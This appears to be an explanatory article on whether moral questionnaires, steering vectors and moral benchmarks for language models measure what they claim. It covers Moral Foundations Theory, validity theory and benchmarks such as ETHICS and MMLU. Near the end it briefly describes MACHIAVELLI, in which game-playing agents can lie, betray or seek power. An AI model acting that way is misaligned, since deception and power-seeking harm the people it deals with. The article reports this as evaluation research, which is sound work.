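# Construct validity of morality measures used to steer and evaluate language models

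## How moral tests and steering vectors work

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the attribute the test is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. It now matters for language models because researchers give them moral questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, score them on moral benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and change their behaviour using "steering vectors" with names like "care" or "fairness". A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal state while the model runs.

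In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built such a vector for care, meaning concern about suffering and harm. They added it to a range of models and gave each one a moral questionnaire. The care score rose in nearly all of them, and it fell when they subtracted the vector instead.

Several explanations fit this result. The most natural is that the steered model gives more weight to suffering when it judges right and wrong. But the vector may make the model agree more readily with any statement, in which case its scores for loyalty and obedience should rise too. Or it may push the model towards gloomy, emotional language, which would raise its score on a questionnaire full of words like "suffering". Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of where the vector came from and which statements the questionnaire contains.

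### From texts to a vector

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Yu and colleagues steered, uses 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where the difference between the points for two texts gives a direction.

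To find a direction for care, a researcher starts with contrastive stimuli, two sets of texts that should differ only in the concept of interest. Set A might contain descriptions of cruelty and set B descriptions of behaviour that harms nobody. The researcher runs every text through the model, records the activations at one layer (Yu and colleagues took them at the last token), averages them within each set, and subtracts:

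v = mean(A) − mean(B)

This method is called difference-in-means. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes it as widely used, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) prefers it to more elaborate methods because it is simple and well supported. An earlier method, activation addition, subtracted the activations for a single pair of prompts, so the vector included every accidental difference between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over many pairs. The two prompts in each pair had the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, one for the behaviour the researchers wanted and one for its opposite.

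Averaging tends to cancel incidental differences that vary in direction from pair to pair, but it does not remove a difference that is the same across pairs. If every text about cruelty is also longer than its partner, the average difference will include length as well as cruelty, however many such pairs are used.

Adding the vector to a running model takes one more line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at the chosen layer, h' is the activation after steering, and α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α moves the model towards set A and a negative α moves it towards set B. Steering does not change the model's trained parameters. The later layers use h' instead of h, which affects the text the model produces.

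The choice of set B strongly affects the vector, though it tends to get less attention than set A. Yu and colleagues used two contrast sets for care, one of violations of other moral principles and one of breaches of mere convention. The resulting vectors could both be called "care vectors", but they need not point the same way. Subtracting breaches of convention leaves everything that separates moral wrongs from harmless ones, including wrongness in general. Subtracting other moral violations removes much of that general wrongness and leaves what is specific to care. Where no matched opposite exists, some researchers subtract the average of the whole dataset, which gives a third possible "care vector".

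According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the recipe isolates a concept if the two sets differ only in that concept. The paper notes that the sets often also differ in length, grammar, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing, and that the vector may encode those differences.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has just two activations per text. The first happens to track how much harm the text describes, and the second tracks how unpleasant it is to read. (Real activations come without labels, which is much of the difficulty.) Four short texts produce these invented values:

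| Text | Set | Harm | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a stray dog. | A | 5 | 3 |
| A girl mocks a classmate's scar. | A | 3 | 5 |
| A woman puts ketchup on her porridge. | B | 0 | 2 |
| A man goes to work in odd socks. | B | 0 | 0 |

The mean of set A is (4, 4) and the mean of set B is (0, 1), so v = (4, 3). If the model's current state is h = (1, 1) and α is 0.5, steering moves it to (3, 2.5). This raises harm by 2, as the researcher intended, but it also raises unpleasantness by 1.5, because the cruel texts were more unpleasant to read.

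The researcher might try to notice this by looking at the four texts. A common check is to project each text onto the vector, which means measuring how far along that direction it lies. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects texts onto the line through the two means to see how well the two sets separate. In the toy example, the cruel texts land at 5.8 and 5.4 and the harmless ones at 1.2 and 0, so the halfway point, 3.1, separates them perfectly.

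The vector correctly sorts all the texts used to build it, but it can misclassify new ones. "A man finds a mouldy sandwich in his bag" describes no harm but is unpleasant, say (0, 6), and it scores 3.6, which puts it on the care side. "A clerk cancels a widow's heating allowance" describes real harm in bland words, say (3, 0), and it scores 2.4, which puts it on the other side.

In this case, a better set B fixes the problem. If we replace the porridge and sock texts with two that are nasty but harmless, at (0, 5) and (0, 3), the mean of set B becomes (0, 4). The vector is then (4, 0), which points only along the harm axis, even though set A has not changed.

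### Moral Foundations Theory and its two tests

The name "care" in Yu and colleagues' experiment comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004 to explain why moral codes differ so much between cultures and yet resemble one another. According to the theory, people everywhere have the same few kinds of moral concern available to them, and cultures build on these to different degrees. The original version lists five of these concerns, called foundations: care is about suffering, fairness about cheating and unequal treatment, loyalty about betrayal of one's group, authority about respect and tradition, and sanctity (or purity) about degradation and contamination. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because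 they hold groups together.

Researchers measure these concerns in people mainly with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ), which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek issued in its 30-item form in 2008. In half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether somebody was harmed emotionally, which is an item for care. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that no virtue matters more than compassion towards people in pain. Each answer is on a scale from 0 to 5, and the six items for each foundation add up to a score between 0 and 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. Two extra items, one of them about whether a person is good at mathematics, are used only to identify respondents who are not paying attention.

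*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a revision, the MFQ-2, developed with data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology.) The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 as their readout, the test used to measure what steering has changed, but averaged equality and proportionality back into one fairness score.

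Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) describes in one sentence an act that violates a particular foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the act is. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used 21 of the vignettes, with a scale from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). In one of its care items, a woman comments loudly on another woman's weight. The full collection also includes acts that are odd but not immoral. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from an enlarged set of these vignettes and used the odd acts as a control.

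On the questionnaire, people report what they think matters to them, while on the vignettes they judge somebody else's conduct. The two measures can give different results. For example, a person may sincerely rank compassion above every other virtue and still see little wrong with the remark about weight.

Yu and colleagues scored each questionnaire item by averaging the options from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than using the single answer the model would print. A model that puts 80% on option 4 and 20% on option 5 scores 4.2. If steering shifts these probabilities to 60% and 40%, the score rises to 4.4, although the most likely answer is still 4.

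### What it takes for a score to be valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Concern for care is a construct in this sense. Nobody can observe it directly, and no single behaviour is enough to tell how much of it a person has. To judge whether a score reflects it, a tester must use a theory to predict what else should be true if the score does.

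Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) X can be used to predict sweating without knowing what it measures. But if somebody claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further findings. X correlates .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though an ambition test should correlate with both. These findings favor the anxiety explanation over the ambition one. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships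 around a construct its nomological network, and they held that a construct without one cannot support a validity claim.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished and named two kinds of evidence for construct validity. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it does not agree too closely with measures of something else. A care score might show convergent validity by agreeing with verdicts on cruel acts, and discriminant validity by not simply rising and falling with the loyalty score.

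Reliability is a weaker property than validity. A test is reliable if its scores stay much the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the day or an equivalent wording. Campbell and Fiske describe both properties as agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, on a scale from reliability, where the methods are as similar as possible, to validity, where they are as different as possible.

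A test can be reliable and still fail to measure what it is named for. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. An activity wheel gave consistent results on repeated testing, with correlations of .83 for hunger and .92 for thirst. But the hunger and thirst scores correlated .87 with each other, so an animal's hunger score predicted its thirst score about as well as it predicted its hunger score on another occasion. Hunger on the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, a box with an obstruction in it. Much of what the wheel measured was probably how animals behave on wheels.

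Questionnaires can also give consistent results without measuring the intended trait. Some people consistently tend to agree with any statement, so their answers look reliable. A language model that picked "4" for every item would be perfectly consistent, but its care score would not measure care. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can even lower validity, because agreement among items supports the intended interpretation only if the theory of the trait predicts that agreement.

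Validity also comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, even though creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores does not reflect creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with success at inventive problems in a laboratory, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that does. That share therefore lies between 36% and 84%, and more studies can narrow the range. Such a range is more useful than a label of "valid" or "invalid", but few moral tests for language models come with one.

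In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick brought these strands together in a single account. He argued that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. He also described two faults that a test can have, sometimes both at once. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a care questionnaire would if it asked only about cruelty to animals. It can also be too broad and let in variation from other sources, such as reading ability or a habit of agreeing.

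In Messick's view, scores depend on who is answering as well as on the items, so evidence that the MFQ measures care in people does not automatically carry over to a language model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Only data can show whether a test keeps its meaning from one group to another, a property called measurement invariance.

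### How a flawed test can hide a flawed vector

Steering uses two measures in sequence. The contrasting texts define the vector, and the readout tests it. Any systematic flaw in the texts carries over to the vector, because the difference between set A and set B is the only information about care used to build it. A good readout would reveal the flaw, but one with the same flaw will make the vector look better than it is.

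Suppose that in the toy model the questionnaire responds equally to harm and unpleasantness, so its score is the sum of the two activations. A step of length one along the clean vector, (4, 0), raises the score by 1. A step of the same length along the contaminated vector, (4, 3), adds 0.8 to harm and 0.6 to unpleasantness, which raises the score by 1.4. The contaminated vector's effect is 40% larger, so a researcher who chooses between the two by their effect on the score will choose the worse vector.

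Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem in schools. Coaching can raise pupils' scores on a mental test. If their classwork improves too, the test was picking up a real change in ability, but if they only get better at taking the test, it is a poor measure of ability. Likewise, when a care vector raises a model's care score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model also shows more care outside the test.

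Yu and colleagues built their vectors from vignettes and tested them on a questionnaire, so a quirk of the vignette format is less likely to produce the whole effect. But Campbell and Fiske treated independence between methods as a matter of degree, and these two instruments are only partly independent. Both come from the same theory, consist of short written statements, and describe violations of care in similar words about hurt and cruelty.

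Anyone who relies on a steering vector's label risks changing more than the label describes. A developer who wants a kinder assistant for people in distress might choose the care vector that raises the questionnaire's care score the most. If that vector resembles (4, 3), the assistant will become more attentive to harm but also more dismal to talk to, and both changes will raise its care score.

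## Deciding what "morality" is supposed to mean

A developer who wants a kinder assistant might want it to notice distress that a user mentions only in passing, condemn cruelty more firmly, rank compassion higher when asked about its values, or treat the user better. Researchers call all of these "morality", but they are different targets, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Target | What the model does | Evidence needed |
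|---|---|---|
| Detecting moral content | Represents a text about theft differently from a text about gardening | It sorts new texts correctly, including bland accounts of serious wrongs and lurid accounts of harmless acts |
| Judging acts | Gives a verdict on a described act | Its verdicts change with morally relevant details and not with irrelevant ones |
| Endorsing values | Rates or ranks general principles | Its ratings hold up under rewording and fit its choices when two values conflict |
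| Acting well | Chooses what to do in a task | Its choices are good across many versions of a task in which it could have done otherwise |

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls detection "a low bar", and one of its experiments shows that a model can meet it without showing any judgment. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, were given 300 short dilemmas, each paired with a neutral sentence. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, distinguished the dilemmas from the neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy on average. This result doesn't show whether the model would approve of the nurse's choice. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the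 model represents the moral tension, not a settled verdict.

A model can also reach the same verdicts as people without drawing on the same values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people where people largely agreed with one another, but their explanations drew on a narrower set of values than people's did.

Steering experiments often switch targets without comment. Yu and colleagues built their care vector from descriptions of violations, which concern detection, but measured its effect with a questionnaire, which measures endorsement. The experiment did not test whether the model behaves well, which is what the developer wants.

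### Foundations, harm or cooperation

Naming a vector "care" also assumes that care is a distinct part of morality. Moral psychologists disagree about this, and their disagreement affects what a good measure should look like.

Moral Foundations Theory is the best-known pluralist account, which holds that morality consists of several distinct concerns. The most persuasive evidence for pluralism comes from judgments about acts that seem to hurt nobody. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1993 study by Haidt and colleagues in which poorer participants in Brazil and the United States judged it a serious moral wrong to privately clean a toilet with the national flag or masturbate with a dead chicken. These judgments would be hard to explain if harm were all that mattered.

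Pluralists also point to the role of intent. People readily excuse an accidental injury, but some experiments suggest that they are less forgiving of an accidental breach of purity, as though separate mental systems handled the two. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) objects that the scenarios in such experiments also differ in how severe and weird the acts are, and in whether they affect oneself or somebody else. These differences might produce all or part of the apparent effect. The same objection applies to any vector built by comparing one foundation's texts with another's.

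Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject both separate moral foundations and the idea that people condemn acts they intuitively see as harmless. They argue that people judge an act by how well it fits a single template, in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The experimenter describes the flag and chicken cases as harmless, but a participant may see damage to the nation or to the man's soul. Royzman (2011) cites some evidence for this from an earlier study of two supposedly harmless acts, spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. Participants' views about harm, broadly understood, were a better predictor of whether they moralized these acts than their negative feelings were.

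Critics can reply that people may see harm because they already condemn the act. Other experiments found that perceptions of harm largely varied with emotional reactions, but did not establish which came first. The theory also becomes hard to refute if "harm" can include anything a person dislikes, so a fair test has to measure perceived harm separately from moral condemnation.

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues start from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. They argue that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they identify seven: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. The main attraction of this account is that its list follows from a theory, whereas the list of moral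 foundations has grown piecemeal. According to Landy and Bartels (2018), the 2004 version had four foundations, and later work added loyalty to make the familiar five. Some researchers now add liberty as a sixth. But game theory can identify problems people have needed to solve without showing that the mind has a separate moral concern for each. The account also has difficulty explaining why most people think cruelty to a stray animal is wrong, since no partner in cooperation loses anything.

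These accounts lead to different predictions about a care vector. If the pluralists are right, adding it should raise the care score well above the others. If Schein and Gray are right, it should also make the model's judgments of betrayal or degradation harsher wherever the model identifies a victim, and differences between foundations should shrink once researchers control for perceived harm. On the cooperation account, a questionnaire built around five foundations has the wrong sections. It has no scale for bravery or property, and its care scale may combine concern for relatives with concern for strangers, even though steering could affect the two differently.

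Yu and colleagues argue that their results favor pluralism over harm-based accounts, because the models they studied represent the moral foundations along separable directions. This conclusion seems too strong. Texts about betrayal and texts about filth differ in subject matter, so a model that represents text well should separate them whichever account is true. Schein and Gray accept that people hold a variety of values but deny that each value has its own mechanism, and finding separate directions for separate topics does not test that claim. Yu and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not know how their directions map onto the harm-based theory.

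Reblitz-Richardson's measurements are similarly ambiguous. Across six foundations (the usual five plus liberty), the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, the average was 0.013. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct, about 75 degrees apart on average, but overlap somewhat. A pluralist can emphasize the separation and a harm theorist the overlap, though the overlap might also be general emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson does not rule out.

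The same study found no sign that the directions fall into the individualizing and binding groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. But six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest p-value the test could produce was 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Moral rules and mere conventions

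Whichever account a researcher prefers, building a morality direction also requires examples of what is *not* moral. Yu and colleagues use violations of social norms and justify the choice by citing the psychologist Elliot Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules.

According to Turiel and his followers, a moral rule, such as the one against hitting people, holds everywhere and does not depend on anybody's authority. Breaking it typically harms someone or violates their rights. A conventional rule, such as the one against talking in class before the teacher calls on you, helps a group run smoothly. It may apply only locally, and somebody with the right authority can suspend it. Breaking it also tends to be less serious.

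To test whether people draw this distinction, experimenters describe a transgression and ask how bad it is, whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another country, and why. For many years the answers fell into the two expected patterns. Kelly and colleagues summarize these findings, which come from participants of several nationalities and religions, some as young as three and a half. Children with autism also drew the distinction, but psychopaths did not.

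Kelly and colleagues noticed that the harmful acts in these studies were nearly always schoolyard acts, such as pulling hair, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 adults about a wider range of harmful acts in an online survey. Each participant saw one scenario in two versions. In six sets of scenarios, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act, and the researchers counted how many participants said the act was OK.

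| Harmful act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor who was drunk on duty | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Participants' judgments also depended on time and place. Many said it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Slavery was acceptable to 11% when set in ancient Greece and Rome and to 7% when set in the American South. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harmful acts do not reliably produce the "moral" pattern of answers, and that the task may not detect a psychologically important distinction.

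The table also supports a more modest conclusion, that authority clearly affects judgments about harm but does not turn most of these acts into matters of convention. In four of the six sets, most people still condemned the act when nobody had prohibited it, and for hair pulling 86% did. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, adds that the contrast between schoolyard and grown-up harms cannot explain the findings, since two of the scenarios were schoolyard ones and gave similar results. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza also criticized the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended it in *On the Morality of Harm*. Quintelier argues that studies of the distinction are systematically confounded. The dispute is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* has eight sections on whether the distinction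 exists, what it consists in and how much it matters.

The dispute matters for steering because of the texts used as the neutral contrast. The "social norm" items in the original vignettes include drinking coffee with a spoon and wearing a large sun hat indoors. These acts are odd, but they are hardly conventional violations in Turiel's sense, since no teacher or boss has a rule about sun hats to suspend. American respondents gave them an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, while the averages for the moral foundations ran from 2.0 to 2.8. A vector that contrasts cruelty with sun hats can therefore pick up rule-breaking and seriousness along with care. Contrasting cruelty with real breaches of convention, such as a guest wearing beach clothes to a funeral, would remove more of the rule-breaking and seriousness.

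The two theories that Yu and colleagues combine are also in tension. The authority vignettes mostly describe people disobeying or disrespecting bosses, teachers, parents and judges. Moral Foundations Theory counts these as moral violations, but Turiel's criteria would classify many as conventional, because the boss or teacher could waive the rule. On Turiel's view, a vector for "authority minus social norms" mostly separates serious breaches of convention from trivial ones.

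*Representations of moral violations* offers a way to reconcile the theories by treating Moral Foundations Theory as an account of which acts count as moral wrongs, and Turiel's as an account of the features people associate with moral wrongs, such as independence from authority. If so, researchers should check both whether a supposedly neutral text belongs to any foundation and whether their respondents think of it as a moral matter. Respondents can differ on the second question. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave most of the "moral" answers even about calling a teacher by his first name. A contrast set of such acts would not be neutral for those children.

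### One trait or an index of many

A test's designer must also decide how the answers relate to the construct. In a reflective measure, one trait causes the answers. If a person's concern about suffering produces their answers to all six care items on the MFQ, those answers should rise and fall together, and dropping one item should make the score less precise without changing what it means. Internal consistency, factor analysis (used to find common causes behind correlated answers) and measurement invariance are appropriate tests of a reflective measure.

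In a formative measure, the answers make up the construct. Socioeconomic status is the usual example. Researchers compute it from income, education and occupation, and nobody expects a hidden quantity called "status" to cause all three. The parts need not correlate, so a highly educated person with a low income is not evidence against the index. But dropping income would change what the index means. Evaluating a formative measure means asking whether it includes everything it should, whether the weights are defensible, and whether the total predicts what it ought to predict.

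Researchers usually treat a single foundation's score as reflective. It is less clear whether an overall "morality score" is reflective too. A harm theorist could treat it that way, with sensitivity to harm as the common cause. For a pluralist it is an index, and the average can hide large differences between foundations. Suppose one model scores 15 out of 30 on each of the five foundations, while another scores 30 on care and fairness and 5 on the rest. Both average 15, even though the second model scores high only on the two foundations that concern individuals.

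The same problem can arise within a foundation. Yu and colleagues, for example, combine equality and proportionality into a single fairness score. If a steering vector raised equality by half a point and lowered proportionality by half a point, the fairness score would stay the same even though the model's answers about who deserves what had changed substantially.

Psychologists can rarely increase a person's concern for care directly and see which answers change, but researchers can add a steering vector to a model and check its answer to every item. If a single concern for care causes the answers to the care items, they should all change. If only the items containing the word "suffering" change, the vector probably tracks vocabulary. A change on every item wouldn't prove there is a single cause, because a tendency to agree would have the same effect. Rewording some items so that agreement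 indicates less concern would help distinguish the two.

### Right answers for the right reasons

A model might do well on any of these measures by reproducing answers from its training data. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, address this problem in a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at co-author Joshua May's university, explains that they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if hospitals relied on it to allocate organs for transplant.

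*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the three difficulties in the roadmap. The "facsimile problem" is that a tester cannot easily tell whether a model is reasoning or repeating patterns from its training data. "Moral multidimensionality" means that a judgment depends on many interacting considerations, some of them morally irrelevant. "Pluralism" is models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

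For the facsimile problem, Haas and colleagues recommend questions that models cannot have seen before. For multidimensionality, they recommend changing the details of a scenario one at a time. A competent model should judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not when planning a surprise party, and its verdict should not change if the lie happens on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Testers should also vary the format, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question when it is multiple-choice and when it is open-ended. For the problem of pluralism, which they do not think a clever test can solve, they suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

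The roadmap is a clear improvement on counting correct verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, share the concern that existing evaluations may not assess moral reasoning adequately. But the roadmap still depends on what morality is, because a tester needs a list of the right considerations to decide whether a model responds to them. Pluralists and harm theorists would write different lists, since they disagree about whether it matters that an act is degrading when nobody is hurt.

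Researchers do not agree on what "moral competence" means either. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to acting well than to having the right reasons. Their test scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, using ethicists' answers as the baseline. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, want a test that does not depend on anybody's moral views, so they test for coherence.

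Libert and colleagues put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Either choice is defensible, so neither counts as correct. The test measures whether the agent's choice stays the same when only the wording changes, whether it moves in a consistent direction as the stakes rise, and whether repeated runs give the same result. In other versions, everyone involved wants the same action and the rules permit it, and the test checks that the agent takes it.

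No model was coherent across all three tasks. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues ran each version of the ambiguous cases 100 times, so chance cannot explain a gap that large. They conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents based on language models. Three tasks with a forced yes-or-no choice are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and someone who thinks two options are equally good has no particular reason to pick the same one every time. But the result undermines any claim about a model's moral conduct that rests on a single wording.

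The overall competence score in this study is a formative measure. Libert and colleagues take the geometric mean of the four properties, which penalizes a low score on any one of them. An agent with 0.9 on three properties and 0.1 on the fourth gets 0.52, where an ordinary average would give 0.70. This is reasonable if an agent needs all four. Libert and colleagues deliberately leave the content of the agent's values out of the score. In the chemical leak, an agent that always waits for permission and one that always intervenes can both get full marks, if each does what everyone wants when there is no conflict.

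## Checking what a moral benchmark scores

Libert and colleagues could test coherence without deciding which answers were right. Most moral benchmarks instead count how often a model's answers match an answer key. The meaning of the score therefore depends on who wrote the key and how they handled questions people disagreed about.

### Answer keys from crowds

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the model predicts whether most people would call it clearly wrong. Breaking into a building counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it. The justice part is about whether a reason for treating somebody differently is reasonable. The deontology part is mostly about duties and excuses. For example, if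 somebody is asked to walk a dog, it is reasonable to reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbors don't walk theirs. In the virtue part, the model matches character traits to behavior, and in the utilitarianism part it ranks situations by how pleasant they are.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabeled them. All were English speakers from the United States, Canada or Britain. For commonsense, justice and deontology, the researchers kept an example only if at least four out of five workers agreed on its label. They took longer commonsense stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

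The four-out-of-five rule is weaker than it looks, and much weaker than the Reddit rule. Suppose 70% of all workers would call an act wrong. If five were chosen at random, at least four would agree with each other about 56% of the time, so this fairly contested act would probably enter the benchmark as a clear-cut case. It would have a 3% chance of entering with the minority's label.

The best model in the original ETHICS experiments averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 98.8% on 400 items from Moral Stories, another two-choice moral dataset, but only 67.4% on 400 items from ETHICS. On the virtue items, all three models tested scored below the 88.3% that a program would get by always giving the more common answer. GPT-5 could hardly have scored so high on Moral Stories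 if it could not tell right from wrong, so its low score on ETHICS probably has a lot to do with the questions and labels.

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabeled 100 random prompts from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts of the ETHICS benchmark. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarianism labels, so a model that shared their judgments exactly would have scored 81% on that sample. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context, and that 18% of the deontology prompts required only knowledge of what is physically impossible, not ethical reasoning.

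The 19% figure is less damaging than it sounds. With 100 prompts, its margin of error is about eight percentage points. Also, the labels record which of two situations a typical American would find more pleasant, and philosophers have no special expertise in judging that.

Their objection to the question itself is stronger. One example ranks learning that you have cancer on your birthday as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day, but nobody in it does anything that could be right or wrong. Utilitarianism is about everyone's well-being, and many utilitarians deny that well-being consists only of pleasure. A high score on this part shows that a model can predict one person's feelings, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model detects moral content, judges acts, endorses values or acts well.

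ETHICS also supplied questions for MMLU, a much better-known test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). MMLU covers 57 subjects, one of which is "moral scenarios". Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists 895 of these questions. Each presents two acts and asks whether each act is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The four answer options are the possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other.

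Early models did badly on this subject, and Hendrycks and colleagues found their weakness on law and morality particularly concerning. But each question asks about two acts at once, which makes a model's moral knowledge look worse than it is. A model that judges 80% of single acts correctly, with independent errors, will get only 64% of the pairs right (0.8 × 0.8). Corey Morris, who compared paired questions with single ones, suggests that the answer options also lower scores. An option such as "Wrong, Not wrong" means nothing by itself, so the model has to judge both acts and then match its verdicts to a letter. The gap between formats seemed to disappear with GPT-4 but remained large in several later Gemini models. It was small in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but moderate when the model's reasoning was switched off. A model's score on this subject could therefore rise because the model got better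 at multiple-choice questions, even if it learned nothing about morality.

### Dilemmas, games and expert rubrics

In MoralChoice (Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), a model chooses between two actions. Some questions are easy, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and others are ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. Annotators marked which moral rules each action would break, but the ambiguous cases have no official right answer. This keeps some of the disagreement that ETHICS filters out, but it means that the probability of a model picking an action in an ambiguous case measures which action the model favors rather than how good its judgment is. The easy cases no longer help much in comparing models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) dropped them because the best models scored about the same as the middling ones.

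MACHIAVELLI, also from 2023, comes closer to testing conduct. An AI agent plays text adventure games in which it can often get ahead by lying, betraying others or gaining power over them. GPT-4 labeled the scenes for these behaviours, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. The score reflects what the agent chooses to do over a whole game rather than how it judges someone else's actions. But people may betray a character in a game without being treacherous in life, and the same may be true of a model that recognizes the genre. Using a single model to label the scenes also hides disagreement, because its labels can be consistent even where people would be divided.

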